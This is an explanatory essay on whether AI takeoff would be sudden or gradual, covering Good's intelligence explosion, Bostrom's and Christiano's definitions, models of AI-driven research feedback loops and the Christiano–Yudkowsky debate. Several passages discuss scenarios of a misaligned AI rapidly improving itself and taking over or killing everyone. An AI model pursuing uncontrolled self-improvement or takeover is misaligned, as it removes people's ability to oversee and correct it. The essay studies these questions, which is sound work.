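# Sudden or gradual AI takeoff, and whether a sudden one would be weird, good or catastrophic

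## What sudden and gradual takeoff mean

AI takeoff is the transition from AI about as capable as people to superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task. Researchers disagree about whether takeoff would last decades or days, whether progress would jump along the way, and whether people would be better off afterwards. A slower takeoff would give governments more time to adapt. Over twenty years, a government could pass a law, see it fail and pass a better one, but it could do very little in a weekend.

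Takeoff has no precise starting point. The community encyclopedia entry *AI Takeoff* defines it as running from "a certain threshold of capability", often human level, to AI that can control the fate of civilization. Many writers date the start from artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, across a wide range of fields. A more lenient definition of AGI puts the start earlier, so two people who expect the same future can give different lengths for the takeoff.

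The classic argument for a sudden takeoff comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*).

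Later writers split Good's idea into parts. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough that progress keeps speeding up by itself. Recursive self-improvement can happen without an explosion. If each advance adds more to the difficulty of the next one than to the AI's research ability, progress slows down even with machines doing all the work. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his argument establishes only recursive self-improvement. His condition about docility is an early version of the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to pursue what its makers intend.

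The idea is older than the famous paper. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to a 1951 talk by Alan Turing, who thought that machines would soon outstrip people once they began to think, and to a 1959 piece by Good himself. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, then described the steps. He guessed that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, but a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. By "explosive" Good meant far faster than ever before in any science, with fields such as medicine making giant strides every month. He tentatively put the date at 1978, which was badly wrong.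 He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it unlikely. His point about the small step from baby to Newton has lasted better. If the whole range of human ability is narrow compared with the development needed to reach it, a machine could cross that range quickly.

### Speed, continuity and the number of projects

People who call a takeoff "sudden" may mean that it is short, that it breaks with the earlier trend, or that one project goes through it while everyone else stays behind. The current dispute dates to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the future of AI on a blog. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades or centuries, as when gears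 led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to pass some threshold, improve itself and quickly leave the rest of the world behind. They disagreed about the length, the trend and the number of projects, which may be why people still use the same word for all three.

Speed is how long the transition takes. Continuity is whether progress stays on its earlier trend, and a discontinuity is a jump in some measure far above what that trend predicted. A toy model in the forum post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* shows that a change can be very fast without any discontinuity. Suppose AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, people produce a steady 100 units of output a year, and AI output starts at a little over 1 unit and triples every year. Total output then runs 101, 104, 111, 133, 200, 400, which is annual growth of about 2%, 7%,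 20%, 50% and 100%. AI output stays exactly on trend throughout, but someone watching only the total would see an ordinary economy turn within five years into one that doubles in a year.

Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, which discusses researcher Tom Davidson's model of takeoff, describes how AI could accelerate AI research. Early systems speed it up a little, better ones speed it up more, and systems near human level do the vast majority of it. Each stage is shorter than the one before, but none is skipped. A discontinuous takeoff would need something else, perhaps a single key insight that takes AI directly from far below human level to human level or beyond.

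"Hard takeoff" can refer to a discontinuity at either of two points, which the wiki entry *Sudden emergence* distinguishes using terms it credits to the researcher Ben Garfinkel. "Sudden emergence" is a jump *to* AGI, from mostly inconsequential systems straight to transformative ones. An "explosive aftermath" is a jump *from* AGI, once the machines start work. The difference matters to anyone hoping for a warning, because only an explosive aftermath could follow years of increasingly impressive systems.

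Progress can be continuous by one measure and not by another. Yudkowsky made this point in a written exchange with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He wrote that one hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction in Chicago, there was indeed a reactor that almost could. The pile of uranium had grown smoothly, but its usefulness had not. So "AI progress will be continuous" is a prediction only once someone specifies the measure, such as the size of the systems, their test scores, their earnings or their power to act in the world.

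Whether one project or many go through takeoff is a separate question from speed, but speed affects the answer. If the leading laboratory is six weeks ahead of the next, it will finish a three-day takeoff before its rival begins. In a five-year takeoff, both will be going through it together for nearly the whole time, unless the leader's advantage compounds. In 1962, Good expected machines to communicate so closely that whether there was one or several would be "a matter of definition", and he supposed that an American machine and a Russian one would probably decide to join together.

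### Two definitions, one by the clock and one by the economy

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6*, takeoff begins when machines reach human level and ends when they are radically superintelligent. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom also identified a point during takeoff, the crossover, when the AI itself begins to supply most of the effort to improve it. His categories don't depend on whether progress is smooth or comes in jumps.

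Christiano proposed a different test in 2018, which Daniel Kokotajlo lists alongside Bostrom's on a page for the research group AI Impacts. Under this test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. Takeoff is fast if no four-year doubling comes before the first one-year doubling.

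Some arithmetic helps. An economy that grows 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. To double in four years it must grow about 19% a year, and to double in one year it must grow 100%. Here is a sequence that passes as slow, with output starting at 100:

| Length of the doubling | Growth per year | Output at the end | Years since the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23 years | about 3% | 200 | 23 |
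| 10 years | about 7% | 400 | 33 |
| 4 years | about 19% | 800 | 37 |
| 1 year | 100% | 1,600 | 38 |

Without the two middle rows, output doubles in 23 years and then doubles again in one. It grows by only about 13% in total over the four years before the one-year doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast. People in the slow sequence live through fourteen years of growth far above normal before the one-year doubling begins, while those in the fast sequence get no economic warning.

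"Slow" is a misleading word for the first sequence. World output has never doubled in four years, and growth of 19% a year is more than six times the 3% in the example's first row, so a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would still be the fastest economic change in history. His test is closer to a measure of continuity than of speed, because it depends on whether the extreme growth arrived through intermediate stages.

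We can check the same pattern against the past by asking whether output ever doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. Kokotajlo looked through estimates of world output going back into prehistory and found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as four thousand years. It also doubled in the six thousand years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, with no earlier doubling on record in as few as twenty-four thousand years. The second case rests on very sparse figures. The Industrial Revolution is not a case, because growth had already sped up enough in the centuries before it. So a fast takeoff by this definition would break a pattern that has held for about five thousand years, but apparently not before then.

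The same future can be fast under one definition and slow under the other. Suppose AI below human level spreads through industry and doubles world output in four years, and then one system goes from human level to superintelligence over a weekend. That takeoff is fast by Bostrom's definition and slow by Christiano's. Now suppose the move from human level to superintelligence takes twenty years in a few laboratories, while regulators and cautious customers keep the results out of the economy, and output doubles in a year once those barriers fall. This takeoff is slow by Bostrom's definition and fast by Christiano's. Bostrom's definition tracks what the machines can do, while Christiano's also depends on how quickly people put them to use, a process called diffusion. Sarma and colleagues treat capability and diffusion as separate points of dispute in their RAND report (language models drafted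 most of its text, with human researchers directing and checking), and that seems right whichever definition one prefers.

The output test also separates extreme cases well but close ones badly, because its cutoff is arbitrary. In the toy model where AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI produces as much as people do. Over the four years before that moment, the economy has grown by about 98%, just short of doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast. If AI output had multiplied by 2.9 a year instead of 3, the four-year doubling would have come first and the takeoff would count as slow, though people living through the two futures could not easily tell them apart.

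Yudkowsky raised a more basic objection in 2021. Christiano had described the fast view as one in which growth leaps from 3% a year to 3,000%. Yudkowsky replied that he expected growth to stay at about 5% until everyone abruptly died, with no measurable 3,000% phase. He was willing to call this a fast takeoff in Christiano's terms if an AI consuming the solar system within days counted as the one-year doubling, but he thought the phrasing missed what his side believed. The forum post *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* likewise calls world output an overrated measure. Even so, the two camps make different predictions under Christiano's definition. Christiano expects a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling, based on how technologies usually improve, and Yudkowsky does not.

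### The shape of the change and its value

None of these definitions covers whether takeoff would be welcome. People who picture a sudden takeoff hold at least three views on that: that it would be weird, with consequences nobody can foresee; that it would be very good; and that it would be a catastrophe.

Good and Yudkowsky agree about how fast takeoff would be but disagree about whether it would be good. Both expected machine intelligence to leave people far behind in a short time once it could improve itself. Good opened his famous paper with the claim that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In 1962 he imagined machines ending disease and giving useful political advice, with unemployment and overpopulation as side effects for them to solve. Yudkowsky expects everyone to die. They differ almost entirely over whether the machine would be docile, which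 is a question about alignment rather than growth rates. In a survey of the arguments, Muehlhauser (2012) also separates the two issues. One claim is that human-level AI would probably lead to an intelligence explosion, and another is that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit them enormously.

"Weird" describes how hard an outcome is to foresee, not whether people would want it, so a weird outcome could be either good or catastrophic. A world of cured diseases and unrecognisable institutions would be weird and good. The writer Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* centres on this strangeness, but the fact that nobody can predict an outcome doesn't by itself show that it would be dangerous.

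Whether a takeoff is sudden or gradual still has some effect on how well it goes, mainly because it affects how much time people have to respond. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists problems that a rapid takeoff would raise, such as what rights digital beings should have and who gets newly valuable resources in space, and warns that there would be no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. It treats these as problems that could turn out well or badly, and could go well with preparation. The forum post *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* goes further, arguing that a slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast, discontinuous one. It argues separately about how likely a slow takeoff is, and either claim could be wrong even if the other is right. A gradual takeoff gives people more chances to notice a mistake, but they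 still have to be able to correct it. A badly aligned system that gains influence over twenty years could end up in the same position as one that gains it in a day.

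## How AI that does AI research could make progress sudden

AI companies already use AI to write code, run experiments and help plan their next models. This is the beginning of recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop that could speed up progress without anyone hiring more people or buying more chips. The obstacle is that ideas get harder to find, because each discovery can only be made once and later gains generally take more work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) mentions two easy gains that AI researchers have already made: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

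A loop like this could make takeoff sudden in the sense of short, with or without a discontinuity.

In this loop, AI improves software, meaning the methods for training and running AI, rather than chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill treat it as the classic case in *Three types of intelligence explosion*. In another loop, better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, which make better AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect loops through the wider economy to be slower. Most arguments for a very fast takeoff rely on the software loop because it doesn't have to wait for new factories.

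### The simplest model

Imagine a company that has a fixed number of chips and uses AI to do all of its research. Software efficiency is how much useful work the AI gets out of each chip. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort doubles.

The returns to research, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort ever put into it doubles. If r is 2, doubling the total effort doubles efficiency twice, so doubling efficiency once takes only 41% more total effort. If r is 0.8, doubling efficiency once takes 138% more.

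Suppose r = 2 and efficiency has just doubled. The next doubling needs about 1.41 times as much new research as the last one did, because the ideas are harder to find. But twice as many AI researchers are now looking for them, so it takes 1.41 / 2, or about 0.71 times as long. With r = 0.8, the next doubling needs about 2.38 times as much research. Twice as many researchers can't keep up with that, and it takes about 1.19 times as long. In general, each doubling takes

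2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. Doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if r is below 1. If r is exactly 1, they all take the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. Here are some examples in which the first doubling takes 12 months:

| r | First three doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 12, 14, 17 | about 295 months |
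| 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 120 months |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5 | about 75 months |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6 | about 40 months |

When r is above 1, the doublings shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. Their lengths add up to about 110 months for r = 1.2 and about 41 months for r = 2, at which point software efficiency in the model becomes infinite, which is impossible. With r = 2, the twentieth doubling would take about half a day and the thirtieth about 23 minutes. No laboratory could plan an experiment, run it and use the result that quickly, however clever its researchers. Even with perfect software, a chip can presumably do only so much work, so r has to fall below 1 eventually. The model is therefore more useful for the first few doublings than for later ones.

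The length of the first doubling also matters, and r doesn't determine it. When AI takes over all of a company's research, a much larger number of AI copies could replace its few thousand human researchers. If this cut the first doubling from 12 months to one, every time in the table would shrink by a factor of 12. Even with r = 0.8, ten doublings would then take about two years instead of 25. Progress would be slowing from the start, so this would not be an intelligence explosion, but it would feel extremely sudden to anyone outside the company.

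### What the model leaves out

The simplest model treats research as a single kind of work, so that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

His own model divides research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. It separates capability, the share of tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research each chip produces on those tasks. If AI can do half of the tasks, people still have to do the other half, so under his baseline assumptions total research output can rise only about sixfold, however many chips a company has. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. These limits depend heavily on how far extra work on one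 task can make up for too little on another. If it can't at all, they fall to twofold and tenfold.

Improving capability alone can't sustain the loop either. If AI learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the company has to spread the same chips across more work. So in Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, and very rapid improvement in one doesn't make up for slow improvement in the other.

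Cunningham and colleagues describe a related way for the loop to stall, which they call a growth spurt. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow down, even though the condition for self-sustaining acceleration held at the start. This could happen because AI may be much better at improving some parts of the software than others. If two processes each use half of the computing power and AI makes one of them need almost none, the total only falls by about half. Some parts are also close to their limits. Code that already runs at 50% of a chip's maximum speed can at most double in speed.

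Scarce computing power may be a bigger problem. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A million AI researchers sharing the chips that a thousand people used to share might spend most of their time waiting. If research depends equally on researchers and on computing power for experiments, doubling the researchers on the same chips raises output by 41% rather than 100%, and the doublings get shorter only if r is above 2, rather than above 1. Most published estimates of r are between 1 and 2, so whether there is an explosion could depend on this assumption.

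But more efficient software also lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If training a given model takes half as much computing power, they can run twice as many experiments of that kind. This helps a lot if small experiments are informative, and much less if researchers have to test each idea on models as large as the ones they plan to release. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who helped write the September paper, had earlier tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing power for experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

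Some software improvements also work only in very large training runs. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. According to Tadepalli's summary, changes that depend on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of only about 2.6. If future improvements are similar, AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would soon run out of improvements they could use. But from 2012 to 2023 researchers had more computing power every year, which gave them reason to look for methods that used it. With a fixed supply, they might have found different methods. Cunningham and colleagues raise this possibility, which historical data alone can't settle.

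Training time can also slow the loop. A company can use faster code for running its existing model immediately, but a better training method has no effect until someone trains a model with it. Suppose r = 2 and no doubling can take less than a month. The loop reaches that limit after eight doublings, or about 38 months, and efficiency then doubles every month. Efficiency no longer becomes infinite in a finite time, but it still grows 4,096-fold every year, so training time alone wouldn't make takeoff gradual.

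### Whether AI can supply its own data and goals

AI also needs data to learn from. Transformer's news article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* covers a dispute about whether AI could produce its own training data quickly enough. Companies can already use AI to produce data in mathematics and coding, where checking an answer is easier than finding one. An AI writes many problems and solutions, and the company keeps those that pass the check. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought also expects AI to find much better ways of learning from little data. Such learning is possible, since a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours.

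Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, told Transformer that better learning wouldn't help where the data doesn't exist. Much of the knowledge needed to run a large computer cluster or manufacture chips is in the heads of the people who do it. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, Reed thinks collecting enough recordings would take months and the first attempt to use them wouldn't work. He thinks delays like these would stretch takeoff out by several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments in which AI learns by trial and error, said the work depends on a small number of human experts and that rushing it would "just produce slop".

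The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, has answered several objections of this kind. Cindy Wu argued that AI can't simply improve its score on some measure of progress, because someone first has to find a measure that is hard to game, and finding one is most of the work of building AGI. Patel replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. He also argued that real improvements in learning show up on many measures at once. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it turned out to be good at generating text and images too.

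This is a fairly strong answer to the worry about gaming, because a trick that raises one score is unlikely to raise all of them. It is a weaker answer to the worry about computing power, because testing whether a new training method helps a model learn video games faster requires training the model and having it play the games.

Patel concedes a lot to the sceptics about data. He funded a study by Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, who compared datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Han found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. But Patel points out that the data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and to generate it artificially. That is machine-learning research, so AI that can do such research could take it over without needing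 experts from every other field.

Patel and McIntyre may both be right, because they describe different stages of training. Han's study covers pre-training, while McIntyre's experts are needed afterwards, when a model practises particular jobs. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering pre-training text gives a one-time boost. They are more hopeful about the later stage, where AI could help design the practice environments.

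Another commenter told Patel that he used AI at work every day and saw no sign of a coming explosion. Patel agreed that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, but he claimed that it may become very good at AI research first. He thinks a system from the next generation or two could then produce as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. Cunningham and colleagues give more weight to the possibility that AI will improve quickly at tasks that computers can check, including making AI software more efficient, but slowly at everything else. A company's algorithms might then improve much faster than before, while the AI it sells improves only a little faster.

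### Estimates of r

In 2025 Forethought published two papers that estimate what would happen once AI does all AI research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared how quickly software had become more efficient in particular fields with how quickly research inputs had grown, and put r between 1 and 4. Davidson and Thomas Houlden used 1.2 as their central estimate, based on computer vision. Tadepalli compares these with a 2024 estimate by Ege Erdil and colleagues from computer chess, two from 2025 by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and one of his own. The last column applies the simple model to each of them:

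| Estimate | Based on | r (range) | Third doubling, if the first takes 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) | 15.9 months |
| Tadepalli | mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) | 11.0 months |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) | 9.5 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) | 9.0 months |
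| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | 6.2 months |
| Eth and Davidson | several fields | 1–4 | 4.2 to 12 months |

Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but four of the six ranges include values below 1. All the estimates may also be too high for a world in which the supply of chips stays fixed. They divide software progress by the growth in researchers alone, but companies were also adding chips during the years covered, and those chips may have contributed to the progress.

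Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of staff at leading laboratories, using logarithms for both. He combines four measurements of efficiency. The most relevant tracks how much computing power open models need to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. The computing power needed fell about 3.2-fold a year, after allowing for better hardware. Across all four measurements, efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year, while staff numbers grew about 2.4-fold a year. The resulting estimate is 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07.

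Tadepalli measures capability by the time horizon used by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he credits 46% of that growth to software. He then estimates how research work divides between short and long tasks, and finds that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The resulting return is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, and anything above 1 is enough.

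To combine these uncertainties, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from the plausible ranges. Efficiency improved fast enough in 56% of the draws and capability in 85%, but an explosion occurred only in the 49% where both did. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. His model also leaves out computing power for experiments, and this omission makes an explosion look likelier than it should. It counts AI with better research judgement than any person only as a gain in efficiency, which may make an explosion look less likely than it should.

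His finding that the rate of efficiency progress matters most is probably more reliable. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the model produces an explosion, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress had an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

An explosion in this technical sense might also not be very sudden. If r is 1.07 and the first doubling takes a year, the next two take about 11.5 and 11 months, and ten doublings take more than eight years. A dramatic acceleration requires either a much higher r or a much shorter first doubling.

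### Whether the loop can sustain itself now

Forethought's papers are about a future in which AI does all the research, whereas Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating without more chips or people. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. On past trends, doubling the efficiency of AI software raises the score by about 4.5 points. They take r to be about 1, meaning that doubling research inputs doubles software efficiency, because both have roughly tripled each year. So for the loop to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain in ECI must double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

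They then estimate how much each point has raised productivity so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies at that time found no clear benefit from using AI in engineering. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is less than the 15% required. A 15% gain per point would have made them about nine times as productive.

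This calculation is rough, as Cunningham and colleagues say, and different inputs can change the result a lot in either direction. They think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated their gains at 1.4 to 2 times, which would make each point worth only 2% to 4%, and the loop would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger. But Cunningham and colleagues also assume that software efficiency triples each year, while a newer estimate by Ho, which counts every stage of training, is tenfold. Using Ho's estimate raises r to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so a point worth 9% would be enough. The conclusion depends on the rate of efficiency progress, just as Tadepalli's does.

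The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In September 2026 he estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the figures of 9% and 15% from Cunningham and colleagues imply that it falls short by a factor of less than two. But their formula gives a result that overlaps with Naam's estimate when the METR survey replaces the Anthropic one, so much of the gap could depend on how far one believes people's reports of their own productivity.

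Naam has better evidence than surveys for part of his case. OpenAI published figures on how often its models complete real research tasks without help. They succeeded on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was about 15 minutes, and the July figure was no higher than the figure for January through July. Benchmark scores would have predicted about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model. According to Anthropic's figures, AI leads or collaborates on more than 90% of the company's research tasks but completes none entirely alone.

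These numbers are good evidence that full automation of AI research isn't imminent, but weaker evidence of how strong the loop is today. A researcher who has to correct an AI every fifteen minutes may still finish a project in half the time, and the loop's strength depends on the total amount of research rather than on how much of it happens without supervision. The tasks also differ from those in METR's tests, as Naam acknowledges, so the comparison with four hours is loose.

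The average of 9% per point could also hide a recent rise. Suppose the first 10 of the 16 points made researchers 1.5 times as productive, and the last 6 raised that to 4 times. Each of the last 6 points would be worth about 18%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point is probably increasing. They cite Anthropic's tests of research decisions, in which its 2025 models chose better than people half the time and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. OpenAI has also said that the share of its research computing used to run AI coders grew 100-fold in six months. That growth shows that OpenAI finds AI coders useful, but it may also mean that research effort is now growing much faster than the calculation assumes. If gains in software efficiency haven't sped up to match, r is lower than 1 and the threshold is higher than 15%.

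## Whether AI progress has come in jumps

A feedback loop can make takeoff short without breaking any trend. There is a separate dispute over whether AI progress would also break from its trend. Paul Christiano expects AI to improve fairly continuously, while Eliezer Yudkowsky expects a jump.

Christiano argues that competition tends to make progress gradual. If a company can build a very useful machine this year, someone could probably have built a slightly worse one last year, and it would still have been worth a lot of money. When many companies are looking for such opportunities, one of them will usually have built it. So AI that transforms the economy should come after AI that nearly does. Christiano's examples are chess programs, ships and computers, all of which improved gradually. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, looks like an exception, because it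 was far better than earlier Go programs. According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano's answer is that too few people cared about computer Go to build the programs that would have come in between. He expects far fewer surprises of that kind if investors put trillions of dollars into AI. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

Yudkowsky's main example of a jump is the step from apes to humans. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase changed very little, while the second led to language, mathematics and nuclear weapons. If AI works the same way, a company could quadruple the size of its models several times with modest results, then do it once more and get something that can take over the world. Yudkowsky also thinks that many inventions, such as the Wright brothers' aeroplane, depend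 on a missing insight rather than on enlarging a design that failed.

Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for technology. A chimpanzee slightly better at science doesn't have more offspring, so an easy improvement in that ability could go unused for millions of years. AI companies do select for usefulness, and they are unlikely to overlook a simple change that would make their product ten times better. Yudkowsky grants that this should change the shape of the curve, but he doesn't think we can infer the new shape from it. His example at the time was GPT-3, which was not much like a slightly worse human because it covered a huge range of subjects but was shallower than a chimpanzee.

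Christiano's reply seems strong because it explains why a jump could happen in evolution and not in industry. However, it covers only the qualities that developers can measure and sell. Developers weren't competing to produce abilities that nobody had thought to test for, and some of those "emergent" abilities did seem to appear suddenly.

The two also disagree about self-improvement. Christiano argues that before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky answers that a tiny difference in design can lead to an enormous difference in the result, as it does in a nuclear reactor. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last, the reaction dies out, and if it is 1.001 times as large, the reaction grows without limit. After 10,000 generations, the first reactor has 0.005% of its original number of neutrons and the second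 has about 22,000 times its original number.

This is right about the result, but it doesn't show how sudden the change would look. At a factor of 1.001, the number of neutrons takes about 700 generations to double, which a reactor can get through very quickly. If a generation of AI takes months, a loop only just past the threshold would be almost impossible to notice. Yudkowsky's argument needs either very short generations or a factor that quickly rises well above 1.

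### Whether a new kind of AI could bring a jump

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made a different case for a jump. He expects language models to stall before superintelligence, and a kind of AI that learns more like the human brain to reach it. Language models learn by imitating text that people wrote, so they become useful long before they match an expert. Byrnes thinks an AI that has to work everything out for itself would get no such head start, and might do nothing impressive until its designers had nearly finished. He guessed that getting from the first results that looked like a step towards AGI to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. The scenario *AI 2027* puts the figure at millions of person-years.

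Byrnes concedes that very profitable inventions rarely go undiscovered for years after they become possible. He found a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a better shape for baseball bats that players adopted in 2025.

Critics replied that the new kind of AI would also work badly at first. Early versions might need a thousand times as much computing power as a human brain, so they would appear in the largest data centres, and companies would combine them with language models. A simple idea can also take a long time to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a language model, but researchers still needed many years to get from there to today's systems. Byrnes had compared his brain-like AI to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and went from skilled to superhuman with little extra work. One critic estimated that this last step took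 30 to 300 times more computing power. Whether that is a large increase depends on how quickly a company can buy chips.

Another exchange was about evolution. One side argued that evolution proceeds by small steps that are each useful, so the brain's way of learning presumably consists of parts that are useful separately, and engineers who copied only some of them should get something that partly works. The other side replied that this doesn't follow if engineers copy the parts in a different order from the one in which they evolved. Engineers who take apart a modern steam engine and reproduce it piece by piece could have a machine that does nothing until they add the last piece, even though the earlier engines it developed from all worked.

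Smooth trends in language models can't refute Byrnes, because he predicts a jump from a new method. For the same reason, it would be hard to find evidence for his view before the jump happened. If language models are already doing most AI research when the new method arrives, they will probably have helped to find it, and the jump would come during a takeoff that had already begun.

### Jumps in older technologies

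Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, introduced arguments for a jump near AGI that she had collected for AI Impacts. She didn't find any of them very compelling, but she suspected she was missing something because many people who had thought about the question disagreed.

AI Impacts also searched for jumps in the history of technology and published its results in 2020. It measured each jump by the number of years the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same improvement. Across 37 technological trends, it found ten events that clearly amounted to more than a century of progress at once, and several dozen that were smaller or less certain. Nuclear weapons were one of the ten, because they were far more powerful for their weight than any earlier explosive. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship far larger than any before it, was another.

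So large jumps do happen, but we can't infer the odds of one in AI from ten events in 37 trends. AI Impacts looked mainly where it thought it might find jumps, so a random sample of technologies would probably contain fewer. The *Great Eastern* also differs from the atomic bomb in that its builders were willing to pay for an enormous ship, and Christiano's argument allows for jumps when someone suddenly spends far more than anyone had before.

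The same jump, measured in years of progress, looks bigger in a slower field. A 2.7-fold improvement is a century of progress in a technology that improves by 1% a year, but about 17 months of progress in one that doubles every year. AI improves quickly, so an advance could astonish its users and still be only a year or two ahead of the trend.

### The record since 2024

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, close to that trend. The blogger nostalgebraist points out on the comment page *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the rate of increase roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024 and was fairly constant before and after. The change came with reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before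 answering.

Growth in METR's time horizons, the lengths of task that AI can complete, sped up at about the same time. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* reports that they grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown about tenfold a year since. It attributes this to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. Companies at first used very little of their computing power for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total computing power. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of the total, it can grow only as fast as the total does, and the post predicts that progress will slow again in 2026 or 2027.

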